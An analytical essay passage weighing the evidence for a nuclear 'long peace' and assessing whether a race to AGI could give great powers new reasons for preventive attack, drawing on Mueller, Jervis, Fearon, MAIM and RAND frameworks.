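If nuclear weapons cut the rate of great-power war to a quarter of its nineteenth-century level, the chance of 73 years without one was about 48 percent, nine times the chance if the rate had stayed the same. The peace is therefore moderately good evidence that something lowered the rate. But it would have been equally likely if horror at the Second World War had lowered the rate by as much, so we cannot tell from the length of the peace which of the two was responsible.

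### Would there have been peace anyway?

In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), the political scientist John Mueller argued that the world might well have turned out much the same without them. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and few who remembered it wanted another. Only the United States and the Soviet Union were capable of starting one, and both had gained from the last. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over direct attacks on major powers. Both governments also believed that a small war could easily become a very large one.

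Mueller disputes the widely held view that only the atomic bomb kept the Soviet army out of western Europe. He argues that even a successful invasion would have left the Soviet Union in Japan's position after Pearl Harbor, unable to stop the United States from mobilizing its economy and fighting for as long as it took. Stalin knew what that economy could do, because during the Second World War it had supplied his forces with more than 400,000 trucks and half a pound of food per soldier per day. Mueller compares a repeat of that war to a jump from the 5th floor and a nuclear war to a jump from the 50th, which is more frightening, though nobody who is reasonably content with life would try either.

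Jervis argued in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a reply published alongside the article, that the two jumps differ in important ways. Most Germans and Japanese survived the Second World War, and many later prospered, but a society might never recover from a nuclear war. A conventional war can also leave a winner. Soviet leaders may have thought their enormous losses were worth bearing both to avoid conquest by Hitler and to gain the influence that victory brought. And a conventional war takes a long time to do as much damage as nuclear weapons could do in days or hours, so governments can hope to negotiate before the losses become unbearable.

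Jervis also doubts that leaders would always have expected another long war. Germany won quickly in 1940, as did Israel in 1967, and for many years most American officials thought the Soviet Union could win a conventional war in Europe without heavy losses. Leaders may therefore think they can fight a conventional war and avoid disaster. This seems to be the biggest weakness in Mueller's argument, since he says that the governments that started both world wars had expected to avoid long wars of attrition.

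Jervis and Mueller agree on much. Jervis accepts that neither superpower had much to gain from war and that Hitler was exceptionally willing to take risks, but he adds that the security dilemma can lead even two satisfied states to fight. Mueller concedes that nuclear weapons would probably make war less likely if another Hitler took power or an unprecedented crisis broke out in central Europe, but he regards this as extra insurance against an unlikely disaster.

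That insurance may have made great-power war much less likely. Suppose the Cold War contained ten severe crises, and fear of another Second World War alone would have kept the chance of great-power war at 3 percent in each, while the added fear of nuclear war lowered it to 1 percent. Without nuclear weapons, the chance of avoiding war in all ten would have been 74 percent, so Mueller would be right that peace was likely anyway. But nuclear weapons would still have reduced the chance of a third world war from 26 to 10 percent.

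### The long decline, conquest and trade

Great-power war was becoming rarer long before 1945. Using Levy's data, which begin in 1495, Fearon finds that the strongest states fought each other about 18 times a century before 1800 and about 5 times a century after Napoleon. If whatever caused this decline is still at work, less of the rarity of great-power war since 1945 is due to nuclear weapons. But the decline came largely in one step. Fearon thinks this fits poorly with the idea that people gradually became more civilised or war gradually less profitable, though it may fit the idea that governments learned to manage their disputes better after 1815. The rate also rose again in the first half of the twentieth century, so there was no steady downward trend that would have continued by itself.

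Lebow's explanation is that conquest gradually stopped winning admiration. If a norm against conquest keeps the peace, it should also protect weak states that have no nuclear weapons, and to a large extent it has. Governments have very rarely annexed a whole country since 1945, and when Iraq tried it in Kuwait in 1990, a coalition drove it out. Nuclear deterrence does not easily explain why so many small, poorly armed states have survived. But Russia tried to seize the capital of non-nuclear Ukraine in 2022, while no great power has tried to conquer a nuclear-armed state. The norm probably reduces the number of wars, but it seems to protect states less well than nuclear weapons do against a great power that badly wants something.

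Trade is a poor explanation for peace between the United States and the Soviet Union, because they bought little from each other. Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914 and fought anyway. Trade could matter more between the United States and China, perhaps through their partners. One theory is that states hesitate to attack a country when they depend on trade with its allies (*extended dependence*). Such dependence seems to reduce lesser military disputes, but *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* reports no significant effect on war.

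### Could the peace be luck?

Some researchers have tested whether war since 1945 looks different from war before it, without assuming a cause. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He counted the deadliest quarter, those with more than about 26,600 deaths, as large. A large war began every 6.2 years on average up to 1939. From 1940 to 2003 there were five, or one every 12.8 years on average.

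To see whether chance could produce a lull like the one after 1940, Clauset simulated many histories, keeping the dates of the wars but drawing each war's size at random from the whole record. About 62 percent of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the real one. He calculates that the postwar pattern would have to continue for roughly another century before one could confidently say that the underlying risk had changed.

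The 62 percent is the chance that a lull like this turns up somewhere in the record. At average rates, we would expect about eight large wars in the particular 64 years after 1940, and would see five or fewer about one time in seven. That is still weak evidence of a change.

A more important limitation for great-power war is that Clauset's data include every war between states, so a war between Iran and Iraq counts the same as one between the United States and China. If nuclear weapons prevented wars among a few great powers while newer states fought each other, the total number of wars might barely change.

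The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, author of *Only the Dead* (2019), reached a similar conclusion about the very largest wars. He counted about two a century, or a 2 percent chance each year. At that rate, the chance of going 81 years without one is 19 percent, and it falls below 5 percent only after about 150 years. This is roughly why he said, in Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, that another 70 to 75 years would have to pass without such a war before one could be confident that the rate had changed.

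Braumoeller also found that states did not start fewer conflicts when nuclear weapons appeared. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), he writes that, leaving aside the world wars, the median rate of starting conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war?*, he considers that fall about the only good news in the data. The fall came more than forty years after the first atomic bomb, so nuclear weapons are an unlikely cause. But these figures cover many kinds of force, including small clashes that nuclear weapons might do nothing to prevent.

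Failing to detect a change in the risk of war also doesn't prove that the risk stayed the same. If the annual risk of a very large war had fallen from 2 percent to 1 percent in 1945, the chance of avoiding one until 2026 would have risen from 19 percent to 44 percent. Halving the risk would be an enormous benefit, but 81 years without such a war would not be enough to reliably detect the change.

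### Comparing pairs of states

Researchers have looked for more evidence by comparing pairs of states with and without nuclear weapons. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) found that the odds of war drop steeply when both states have them, but that disputes and wars are more likely when only one does. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller 2015) disagreed. Earlier work had implied that two nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, but Bell and Miller used methods they consider more appropriate and found no significant difference in the likelihood of war.

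A number as large as 2.7 million is suspect because statistical models tend to produce such figures when one group in the data has had no wars, which pushes that group's estimated risk towards zero. But a small group may have had no wars by chance. By 2000, pairs of nuclear-armed states had accumulated roughly 700 pair-years (one pair for one year), many of them between friends such as Britain and France. If every pair of states had a 1 in 1,000 chance of war each year, with or without nuclear weapons, there would have been about an even chance of no wars in those 700 pair-years. A single war would raise the estimated risk from almost nothing to 1 in 700, which is higher than the assumed 1 in 1,000. The result can therefore depend on whether the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999 counts as a war.

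Neither result provides much evidence about great powers in particular. Bell and Miller's finding does not establish a deterrent effect, but it does not rule out a large one.

The studies also disagree about pairs in which only one state has nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict in these pairs but no more war, which they attribute to states expanding their interests after getting the bomb. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* reanalyses their data, allowing for other differences between pairs of states, and finds a robust deterrent effect but no robust emboldening effect.

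Rauchhaus thinks his results support the stability-instability paradox, the idea that states feel freer to use limited violence when they trust nuclear weapons to prevent a full-scale war. Some of that violence may be indirect, as when each superpower armed the other's opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier results were mixed because researchers overlooked such conflicts. They find that two nuclear states are significantly more likely to fight each other indirectly. If so, nuclear weapons may have moved some great-power conflict into other countries, which would count as a fall in great-power war even if no fewer people died.

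### Crises and clashes between nuclear states

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 shows that nuclear weapons can both create a reason to fight and restrain leaders. The crisis arose because the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. But President Kennedy was willing to compromise, and Jervis attributes this partly to a fear that someone further down the chain of command would make a disastrous mistake. When Kennedy heard that an American spy plane had strayed over the Soviet Union, he remarked that "there is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word."

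Mueller notes that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, seems to have thought about the world wars as much as about nuclear destruction. That may be true, but Kennedy worried about an accident that neither leader would have time to correct, which was less of a danger with conventional forces. If the crisis had, say, a one-in-five chance of ending in war, the peace since then is partly luck, even if nuclear weapons made leaders more careful.

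In March 1969, less than five years after China's first nuclear test, Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, on their shared border. The clashes killed at least dozens of soldiers, so nuclear weapons do not prevent all direct fighting between major powers. The death toll stayed well below 1,000 battle deaths, the usual threshold for a war, but it is hard to know whether nuclear weapons were the reason. China's arsenal was so small that Soviet leaders considered destroying it. Mueller cites evidence that they also feared a war with a poorly armed but extremely populous country, and they would have had reason to fear that even if neither side had the bomb.

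India and Pakistan are not great powers, but they provide the most direct evidence of how rivals with nuclear weapons behave. In 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir and occupied mountain positions near Kargil. India drove them back in fighting that killed roughly a thousand soldiers. It used its air force but kept its planes on its own side of the line. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, argues that nuclear deterrence best explains why the conflict did not become a full-scale war. Deterrence may also help explain why Pakistan took the risk, since it could expect India to hold back.

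The history before 1998 weakens the comparison. India and Pakistan fought wars in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971, but then went 27 years without one before the tests, although both had probably acquired a basic nuclear capability late in that period. No other pair of states is a natural comparison, so Goldsmith (2021) combined other pairs into an artificial one that resembled India and Pakistan before they had nuclear weapons. He did the same for China and India, and for North Korea and the United States, and found only limited support for the stability-instability paradox.

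The fighting in May 2025 went further in some ways than Kargil. In April, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India fired missiles at sites in Pakistan, including some in Punjab, the country's most populous province. Both sides then attacked military targets with drones and missiles, and India struck several air bases before a ceasefire on 10 May. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* describes how India's response intensified over three crises, in 2016, 2019 and 2025.

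Neither army tried to take a large part of the other's territory, as the theory predicts. But India apparently concluded that it could strike deeper each time without starting a nuclear war. A series of limited clashes is less reassuring than it looks if governments learn where the nuclear threshold is by moving closer to it.

### How secure are the arsenals?

All of this assumes that nuclear states can retaliate after an attack. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have long questioned that assumption. In 2006 they modelled a surprise American attack on Russia and concluded that it would have had a good chance of destroying all of Russia's long-range nuclear weapons. They later argued that more accurate missiles and better sensors were making it easier to destroy even hardened or hidden forces. They think this helps explain why nuclear powers still compete so hard over their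 arsenals, which they would have less reason to do if their ability to retaliate were secure.

Their argument is a good reason not to treat second-strike capability as permanent. But a high chance of success may not be enough to justify an attack. Suppose an attacker has to destroy 300 weapons and has a 99 percent chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is only 5 percent. Against 20 weapons it is 82 percent, so small arsenals are much more vulnerable, but that still leaves an 18 percent chance that at least one weapon survives and could destroy a city. Fearon adds that nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions, so a leader would have little reason to trust an estimate of its success. The target can also respond to a growing threat by moving or hiding its weapons. Whether AGI could overcome these obstacles is a separate dispute.

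There is a little evidence that an arsenal's survivability matters more than its size. *Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins and colleagues, re-examined past nuclear crises and found no convincing link between having the larger arsenal and getting one's way. States with an assured second-strike capability won more often, but Higgins and colleagues warn against strong conclusions because nuclear crises are so rare.

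Vulnerable arsenals might even make conventional war less likely. In the model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024), a stronger temptation to strike first with nuclear weapons greatly reduces the chance of conventional war, because leaders fear that such a war could easily turn nuclear. But the wars that did break out could be far worse. Suppose that a crisis between states with secure arsenals has a 10 percent chance of leading to conventional war, and that one such war in a hundred becomes nuclear. If vulnerable arsenals cut the chance of war to 2 percent but caused one war in five to become nuclear, war would be one-fifth as likely and nuclear war four times as likely.

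## The argument that a race to AGI would give great powers a new reason to attack

Great powers have seriously considered preventive attacks on each other's nuclear programmes or arsenals at least four times since 1945, and each time they held back. Some analysts fear that AGI could lead them to attack, because the first country to build it might become so powerful that waiting would be too dangerous for its rivals. An influential version of this argument appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Wang, the founder of an AI data company. The paper is mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which might follow soon after AGI.

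The argument has six premises:

1. The first state with AGI gains a large and lasting lead.
2. The lead holds even against a rival with nuclear weapons.
3. The rival sees this coming in time to act, and believes it.
4. The leader cannot credibly promise restraint.
5. An attack would work at a bearable cost.
6. No earlier technology combined these features.

An attack makes sense only if the first five premises are true, or if the rival's leaders think they are. The last premise matters only to whether the reason for attacking is new. The first five can be unlikely to all be true even if each is probable. If each had a 60 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 8 percent.

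### How large a lead, and for how long?

People who expect a large lead usually expect it to come from AI that improves AI. If AI systems do the research that produces their successors, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, a process called an intelligence explosion. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think its early stages may already be visible, because AI coding agents play a crucial part in building new AI. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

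Suppose one country reaches this point a year before its rival and then advances ten times as fast as before. When the rival gets there, the leader will have made ten years' worth of progress at the old rate. But the rival will be only one year behind in time, and can expect to make the same progress over the following year. The lead will last only if the leader uses its year ahead to stop the rival from catching up or to gain something the rival cannot match later.

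The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that any country will hold a lead for that long. They expect the major powers to reach important milestones at about the same time, and point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed with Western ones despite American export controls. They add that a country with a temporary lead would be less willing to gamble on it because the country would not know how large the lead was or how long it would last.

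Brundage, who fears that the race could end in war, gives another reason to doubt that a lead would last. He thinks AI companies are far from ready to stop skilled government hackers from stealing their systems. Unless that changed, other states would be close behind, limited mainly by their computing power. A country with many more advanced chips could therefore keep part of its lead even if its systems were stolen.

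Better AI also takes time to strengthen an army. Fearon imagines an AGI with a brilliant plan for a drone swarm. People would still have to build the factories and work out how to use the drones, which would involve thousands of decisions by organisations with conflicting interests. In the power-shift model, rivals can adjust to a large change in strength if it comes slowly enough, so an AGI lead that took ten years to affect armies would be much less dangerous than one that took a year.

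### Would the lead hold against nuclear weapons?

Even a large lead might not threaten the survival of a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon thinks AGI could cancel the main effects of nuclear weapons only if it let its owner destroy all of a rival's weapons in one attack or defend against them almost perfectly, and he thinks neither is likely. Without either capability, even a much richer and better-armed country could not safely invade its rival or easily force it to give up anything vital.

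A disarming attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at almost the same moment. Even the best plan would depend on a huge number of sensors, missiles and people working as intended. If, for example, 5,000 separate steps all had to succeed, and each had a 99.99 percent chance of success independently of the others, the attack would have a 61 percent chance of working. If each step's chance were 99.9 percent, the attack's chance would be less than 1 percent. A leader probably could not learn from peacetime tests which figure was right, because the enemy would not be hiding its weapons as it would in a war.

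The target could also make the attack harder. Fearon suggests using decoys, keeping bombers in the air, and moving submarines into lakes such as Superior or Baikal, where enemy navies could not hunt them. He draws on Edward Geist, who wrote *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) and argues that combining data from so many sensors may be a problem no computer can solve.

An AGI might instead attack the systems that carry launch orders. In response, governments could isolate those systems further from outside networks and give senders and receivers printed tables of random codes. Disabling communications would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

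Fearon considers a perfect defence even harder to achieve. Missiles can change course at random, and an AGI could not predict those changes, just as it could not predict a coin toss without detailed information about the toss. Even if missile defences became nearly perfect, a state could hide small nuclear devices inside a rival's borders or release nuclear-armed underwater drones near its ports. Smugglers get large quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. Concern about American missile defence already seems to have contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself.

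Some of these countermeasures are alarming. A government that found foreign nuclear devices hidden in its cities might well treat them as an act of war. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence could bring new dangers, and that even a partial improvement in one side's ability to disarm the other could make both sides more fearful in a crisis. He also thinks AGI could help a state seize territory that its opponent values less than its own survival. For example, China might use better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. An AGI lead could therefore matter a great deal in some disputes without threatening any great power's existence.

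Fearon admits that he has no answer to some imaginable threats, such as an AGI that could brainwash a country's leaders. But he thinks a useful policy debate is impossible if people can assume AGI has any power they imagine. He compares such debates to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI really could do anything, he argues, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with that much power.

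Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. They make this point about the danger of losing control of superintelligence, but it also applies to nuclear deterrence. Elsewhere they suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

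This is a good reason not to put the probability at zero, but not a reason to think it is high. Fearon's obstacles still suggest that it is low, at least in the first years after AGI. How much a low probability should worry a rival depends on what it is the probability of. If AGI gave its owner a plan for a disarming attack with a 10 percent chance of success, the rival would have little to fear, because hardly any leader would risk retaliation on those odds. A 10 percent chance that AGI would make such an attack almost certain to succeed would be much more frightening, because the rival might then face an opponent that could strike safely, and might not find out in time.

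### What rivals would see and believe

Karl Mueller claims that leaders' beliefs matter more for stability than the real state of the technology, which makes Fearon's argument less reassuring. Even if Fearon is right, leaders in Beijing or Washington who think otherwise may attack to prevent something that would never have happened. Brundage thinks commercial and military competition could lead governments to assume the worst about their rivals' progress. The superpowers had years during the Cold War to develop ideas about deterrence and habits of communication, but the situation with AI could change within weeks or months.

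There is a little evidence that such beliefs affect what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises that asked participants how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. But the participants did not have to face the consequences, and "more aggressive" need not mean a military attack.

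A rival also has to notice the danger early enough to act. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of what it can do are often wrong. Vaynman and Volpe expect breakthroughs to be fairly visible because private companies have commercial reasons to announce them, but they warn that governments could hide military uses behind civilian ones. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long, uncertain period before AGI, and that a faster and more open race could reduce misunderstandings. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous. But a race could be both fast and secret, which would combine the speed that worries Brundage with the risk of misunderstanding that worries Kreps.

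Public statements give little sign that either government has accepted the full argument. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States is ahead of China and will stay there. His words suggest that he strongly wants to win, but they do not show that he thinks losing would threaten the country's survival. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Yet the United States has repeatedly loosened its technology export controls, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that a small Chinese gain could be fatal.

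China's leaders seem even less committed to the idea. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as though it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States almost entirely constructed the story of such a race. But a government seriously considering an attack would probably not publicise its fears, so public silence is weak evidence. Still, Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which would make preventive war less likely, though policymakers may take it more seriously as AI improves.

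How long it lasts depends partly on when AGI arrives. The median estimate in the 2023 survey was that AI would have an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. In 2025 Mueller wrote that he did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and that major economies and militaries would then need more than a few years to adopt it widely. In the same volume, Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues reported that estimates of the time until AGI had fallen quickly, that many people expected it within a decade, and that a few claimed it had already arrived.

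If Brundage is closer to the truth, governments have much less time than Mueller assumed to protect their arsenals and negotiate. Fearon also thinks a shorter timeline could be more dangerous because it might cause panic. But even if AGI comes in 2027, Mueller could still be right that it would be adopted slowly, and so affect military power slowly. That assumption matters more for preventive war than his assumption about the arrival date.

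A Chinese leadership that expected AGI soon might still prefer not to attack. Mueller suggests that it might let the Americans make the breakthroughs first and then put the technology to better use. China's priority would then be to steal the results of American AI projects, and attacking those projects would be counterproductive. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Waiting makes sense if being a year late would do China little harm, but it would be disastrous if the United States could use that year to shut its rivals out. China's choice would therefore depend heavily on how long it expected the American lead to last.

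### Can the leader promise restraint?

If AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, the leader could promise in advance to share the benefits and leave its rivals alone. A rival that trusted this promise would much prefer it to war. But the advantage would give the leader a reason to break its promise and leave nobody able to punish it for doing so, which makes this an extreme form of the commitment problem.

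A rival that attacked the leader in the race might be giving up a large gain. If AGI made the world economy ten times larger, a country whose share fell from half to a tenth would be twice as rich as before. The rival would benefit from peace if it kept that tenth, but nothing would oblige the leader to leave it that much.

A rival with nuclear weapons would be in a better position. If Fearon is right that those weapons would still deter, the leader could not take everything, because the rival could threaten to retaliate to protect its vital interests. A broken promise would then harm the rival without destroying it. The claim that no promise of restraint could be enough therefore depends heavily on AGI overcoming nuclear deterrence.

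Mueller discusses several ways the country leading the race could make its restraint more believable. American and Chinese companies could exchange technology or develop some AI together. A multinational project could reassure Beijing even without China in it, if America's allies seemed likely to restrain Washington. The United States could also deliberately leave its AI infrastructure open to attack, so that a rival could punish it for misbehaving. Mueller notes that this would work only if the rival thought it could do enough damage, and that it would be difficult to arrange when many private companies own the data centres. It would also conflict with efforts to protect the data centres. A country with a decisive advantage could presumably remove the vulnerability later, so this approach would reassure rivals mainly during the race.

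Inspections are the usual way to back up a promise, but Vaynman and Volpe think AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses look alike and are closely connected, so inspectors who saw enough to check an agreement would also see military and commercial secrets. A visit to a nuclear power plant, by contrast, reveals little about a country's conventional forces. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military AI to use distinct hardware, watermarks or safety protocols, so that outsiders could tell it from civilian AI. This could reduce suspicion about what each side has already deployed, but it would do less to reassure a rival about what the leader might do with AGI later.

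AI might itself help with the problem. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could monitor arms control agreements and enable countries to make binding commitments. For example, a government might train its AI to refuse to help dominate other countries, and let its rivals examine it. The rivals would have to be confident that the training had worked and that the government wasn't hiding another AI. These tools may also arrive too late, since rivals need reassurance before the leading country has AGI.

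Mueller's more modest advice is to offer rivals benefits that continue only while they behave well, and to design agreements so that neither side gains much by cheating. He also warns against assuming that the United States and China will stay as hostile as they are now, which matters because states that do not expect to fight each other need much less backing for their promises.

### Sabotage and its costs

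In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues treat the temptation to attack as a possible source of stability. They describe a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that expectation should deter states from trying.

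*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and the corruption of AI models to the destruction of data centres or of the supply chain for AI chips. Its historical examples include Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. It adds that a state might sabotage even a rival whose intentions it did not fear, to stop that rival from building an AI that nobody could control.

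As in Debs and Monteiro's model of nuclear programmes, such a threat works best when everyone can see what a state is building. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concludes that mutual sabotage would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and do enough damage to it. A secret project, or one its owner thought safe from sabotage, could bring back the danger.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher at RAND, disputes both conditions. According to the essay, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably not be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious moment to attack. A country enriching uranium has to pass through stages that outsiders recognise,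 but AI could improve gradually, with no single advance seeming worth a war.

Physical attacks on AI would also be harder than the raids on Iraq and Syria, where one reactor was essential to each programme. Mueller thinks crippling the extensive American AI industry would take far more than a few small strikes, and that American nuclear and conventional forces would do much to deter an attack on that scale. China's nuclear arsenal is smaller, but he expects it to have much the same effect. A cyberattack or secretly corrupting a model would be less likely to lead to war because the attacker could hope to hide its role, but attacks that are easy to hide may also achieve less.

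Limited sabotage could still be tempting if the race were close. A state six months behind could catch up by delaying its rival for six months, while a state three years behind would have to repeat such attacks many times. Mueller observes that if a state has almost nothing to lose by attacking, even a very low chance of success may not discourage it. But a series of small attacks, each of which seemed safe, could eventually provoke a large response.

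Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see advantages in mutual deterrence because it would slow both sides down. But they worry that if better surveillance and computer security made covert sabotage impossible, a state that wanted to stop its rival could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

The same worry makes it hard to judge proposals to protect AI from attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead. Resilience lowers the expected benefit of an attack. But under MAIM the leader holds back because it is vulnerable, so protecting it would weaken that restraint. Resilience therefore looks more helpful the less one expects the threat of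 sabotage to work.

The worse a government considers subjugation compared with nuclear war, the less certain it would have to be of subjugation before attacking. Suppose that an attack would halve the chance of subjugation by the leader but add a 10 percent risk of nuclear war. A government that thought subjugation half as bad as nuclear war would attack only if it put the chance of subjugation above 40 percent. For one that thought them equally bad, the threshold would be 20 percent. If an attack would reduce the chance of subjugation by only a fifth, the threshold for a government that thought them equally bad would rise to 50 percent, and one that thought subjugation half as bad would never attack.

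Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless activity in data centres. But they think either might risk it if the alternative were a rival with a decisive advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. This would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and they think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

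### When an attack would be likeliest

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, combine many of these points in a framework for RAND. They conclude from three scenarios that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sets out the framework's four variables in his newsletter, quoting the paper at length (Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*).

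The first variable is the expected shift in the balance of power. A large, fast and lasting shift creates the most pressure to attack. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that is behind may expect to catch up. The second is how well an attack would work, which depends on whether AGI requires a few vulnerable data centres or many dispersed and protected ones. The third is the harm the attacker would suffer, including from retaliation. An attacker would have to believe both that force could stop its rival and that it could avoid an equally terrible general war.

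The fourth variable, which is mainly political, is whether leaders think conflict is inevitable, either because the rival will attack or because it will make excessive demands once it is stronger. If Britain were about to build AGI, the United States would not bomb British data centres. The sceptics who trace war to political quarrels are therefore right about part of the danger, since AGI would be a reason to attack only a state whose intentions already seemed threatening.

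Burdette and Demelash find that pressure to attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. They also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

In the power-shift model, a race to AGI could give a state a reason to attack. Suppose that AGI adds 40 percentage points to its owner's chance of winning a war until the rival has it too, and that the stake is worth 10 in total, as in the earlier examples. Both states face the same shift, though their prospects today differ.

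| | Chance of winning now | Chance of winning next year | Would attack if war costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| State whose rival is about to gain a monopoly | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 |
| State about to lose its own monopoly | 0.9 | 0.5 | 8 |

The state with the monopoly can accept much more damage from war because it is more likely to win. If the damage were 6, it would attack, while a state facing a rival's future monopoly would not. But a nuclear exchange could easily do more than 8 in damage to either side, so the monopolist would also hold back unless AGI protected it from retaliation.

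If beliefs about AGI can make an attack more likely, warning governments about its power could be risky. Clark calls this a trap for people who work on AI policy, because keeping leaders uninformed seems irresponsible, but persuading them that AGI will be decisive might encourage war. Mueller advises a leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential while its rival is insecure. He acknowledges that companies seeking investment have strong incentives to exaggerate it, and that their claims reach a much wider audience than the government's.

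### Has any earlier technology been like this?

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 had several of the features that supposedly make AGI a new reason to attack. The United States had a large lead in an immensely powerful weapon, Soviet leaders knew it, and the United States could not easily promise restraint. In 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but it intended to keep its bombs until the controls were in place, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal.

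If Burdette and Demelash are right that a monopolist has the stronger temptation to attack, the United States should have felt it. It held back, partly because its leaders thought they had more time. The Soviet Union responded to the American lead by spying and building its own bomb, much as Mueller suggests China might respond to an American lead in AI. The precedent weakens the idea that a monopoly on a decisive technology must lead to war, but it is only one case, and the Soviet Union did not yet have nuclear weapons to lose.

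Missile defence comes closer in that respect. In 1983 President Reagan announced a plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, which would have cancelled the Soviet nuclear deterrent if it had worked perfectly. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States to stop it, but a perfect shield was never close to completion, and Moscow had years to prepare. Russia later responded to American missile defences with weapons such as Poseidon that could get around them.

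AGI could differ from both precedents in speed and breadth. The United States built more bombs during its four-year nuclear monopoly, but it could not use them to design better bombs or make its economy grow faster. An intelligence explosion could improve a country's weapons, economy and cyberattacks together, perhaps too quickly for its rivals to respond as the Soviet Union did to the bomb. Without an intelligence explosion, a state that fell behind would probably have time to copy the leader's AI and protect its nuclear weapons, so it would have much less reason to attack.

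## Other ways AI could affect the decision to fight

AI could also make war more or less likely without matching human abilities or making anyone afraid of a rival's future strength. It could lower the losses a government expects from using force, make it harder to judge who would win, or change the advice leaders get and the time they have to consider it. In July 2025 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists carried an article by RAND researchers, *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't*, which argues that nuclear deterrence and other restraints would prevent a major war. This argument is more convincing about the risk from lower expected losses than about the risk from bad advice.

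### Machines in place of soldiers

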